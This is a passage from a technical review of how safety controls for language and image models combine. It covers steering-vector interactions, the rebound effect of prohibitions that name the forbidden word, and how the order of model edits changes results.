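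*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports less encouraging results. Every method it tested for combining two vectors weakened the traits by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated. Many outputs were also somewhat incoherent. Placing the vectors at different layers seemed to amplify both traits so much that the text got worse, whereas placing them at the same layer with equal lengths kept it more coherent. The two studies steered different traits, so differences in how much the vectors overlap could explain part of the disagreement, as could differences in strength.

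A developer can also train vectors to avoid conflict. *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) adds a penalty that pushes the vectors toward right angles with each other, and gates that switch most of them off for any given token. The method allows some overlap where traits have related meanings and the overlap improves the results.

It makes sense to put vectors at right angles when each has its own purpose, such as language and brevity, or one control against nudity and another against violence. When two controls target the same harm, the angle between each vector and the direction of the harm also matters. The experiments by Kang and colleagues don't cover that case because none of their vectors targets a harm.

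### Instructions that name what they forbid

To follow the instruction "do not mention sheep", a model has to process the word "sheep", which may make the word more likely. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested this on nine open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Their 5,000 prompts give a topic, forbid a word and then add up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They measured

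$$\Delta = \log_2 p(\text{word}) - \text{average of }\log_2 p(\text{word})\text{ after the longest texts}$$

so a value of 1 means that the word is twice as likely as after the longest texts, where the instruction should have lost most of its force.

The forbidden word's probability was highest right after the instruction. Adding related text that avoided the word produced the strongest rebound, and adding repetition produced the weakest. Unlike the other models, GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound, so the effect doesn't simply grow with model size.

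Mann and colleagues switched off attention heads one at a time in Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model, to see which ones affected the forbidden word. (Attention heads carry information from one token to another.) Heads in layers 0 to 7 tended to suppress the word, those in layers 8 to 16 had mixed effects, and the heads that amplified it most were in layers 12 to 17. About 15 to 20 of the model's more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound.

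The baseline makes it hard to attribute the increase to the word "not". Language models often repeat words from the prompt, so a prompt that mentioned sheep without forbidding them might also raise the word's probability. Comparing the two kinds of prompt would isolate the effect of the prohibition. The tests also measured probabilities after template prompts, and a word can become far more likely but still rarely appear in a finished answer.

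The same explanation doesn't fit the Policy reminder's poor results, even though the reminder names nine kinds of forbidden content. Policy by itself made the model refuse slightly more often, so naming the harms can't have done more damage than good in that case.

### Does the order matter?

*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) tested 417 combinations of changes to a finished model, mainly on Llama-3 8B. The changes were knowledge editing (replacing individual facts), unlearning, and compression (making the model smaller or reducing the computation it needs). They were applied one after another, and all of them alter the model's weights, so they are not inference-time controls.

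If a change succeeds at a rate $\kappa_1$ in one order and $\kappa_2$ in the other, the two main measures at a single setting are

$$\text{order-free error} = 1-\max(\kappa_1,\kappa_2), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |\kappa_1-\kappa_2|$$

(The paper prints "min" in the first formula, but its description and results fit only "max".) An error near zero means at least one order works. High sensitivity means the other order works much worse.

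Order mattered much more for some pairs than for others. Gradient ascent, an unlearning method, trains the model to make unwanted text less likely. When the researchers combined it with LoRA, which edits facts by training small additional matrices, the edits succeeded 100% of the time in one order and 0% in the other. With RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the model's activations on unwanted topics, order changed the edits' success rate by at most one percentage point. Gradient ascent can badly damage a model's general knowledge, which may explain why its position matters so much.

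With compression, the best order depended on the method. When compression removed weights, compressing before editing usually worked better. When it stored weights less precisely, the better order differed between two popular methods. Unlearning generally worked better before compression. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also found that an ordinary knowledge test can miss the effect of order. For one pair of methods, the order barely changed the test score but changed the success of edits by 24 points.

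For inference-time controls, the stages often fix the order, because a prompt edit has to come before an output filter. Two controls at the same stage can run in either order. The order makes no difference if both only add fixed vectors, but it can matter if one removes a component. For example, an activation might be $(0.5, 0)$, with the unsafe direction along the first axis. One control removes the unsafe component, and another adds $(0.6, 0.8)$ for a different purpose. Removing first gives $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has a larger unsafe component than the original, while adding first gives $(0, 0.8)$. This suggests running the control that removes the unsafe component last, but none of the studies of defences or steering vectors tested this.

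### How the results compare with those for images

Adding safety text made a control less effective both with the Policy reminder and with the long lists of harms that Xiang and colleagues gave to SLD, although the losses were much larger for images. Combining different kinds of defence helped in language models and also in DTVI, where a text edit and an attention change worked well together. Such combinations do not always help, however. Stating the intention did not help fine-tuning on MOSSBench, and the Embedding Sanitizer did not help SafeGen.

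The evidence that angles predict safety is stronger for language models than for image models. Image researchers have measured angles between safety directions but have not tested whether these angles predict a stack's harmful rate. The regression by Li and colleagues suggests that this test is worthwhile. Removing the refusal direction had only a weak effect, which suggests that the test should not rely on a single reference direction.

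Long and colleagues got their largest gains by adding reminders or worked examples to a fine-tuned model, whereas Shin and colleagues found that guidance added little to strongly retrained versions of DUO and sometimes made them less safe. The strength of retraining may explain the difference. Without an added control, the fine-tuned LLaVA model refused only 20% of the harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench, which makes it more like the weakly retrained versions of DUO, where guidance helped with violence.

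The rebound after "do not mention" has a different mechanism from the reverse activation that brief early negative prompts can cause, although the two look similar. The forbidden word is part of the language model's prompt, while an image generator subtracts a separate prediction for the unwanted object. The layers that Mann and colleagues identified also don't correspond to denoising steps, because a language model runs through all its layers for every token. None of these studies varied which tokens of an answer each control acts on, which researchers would have to do to test whether the image results on timing hold for language models.
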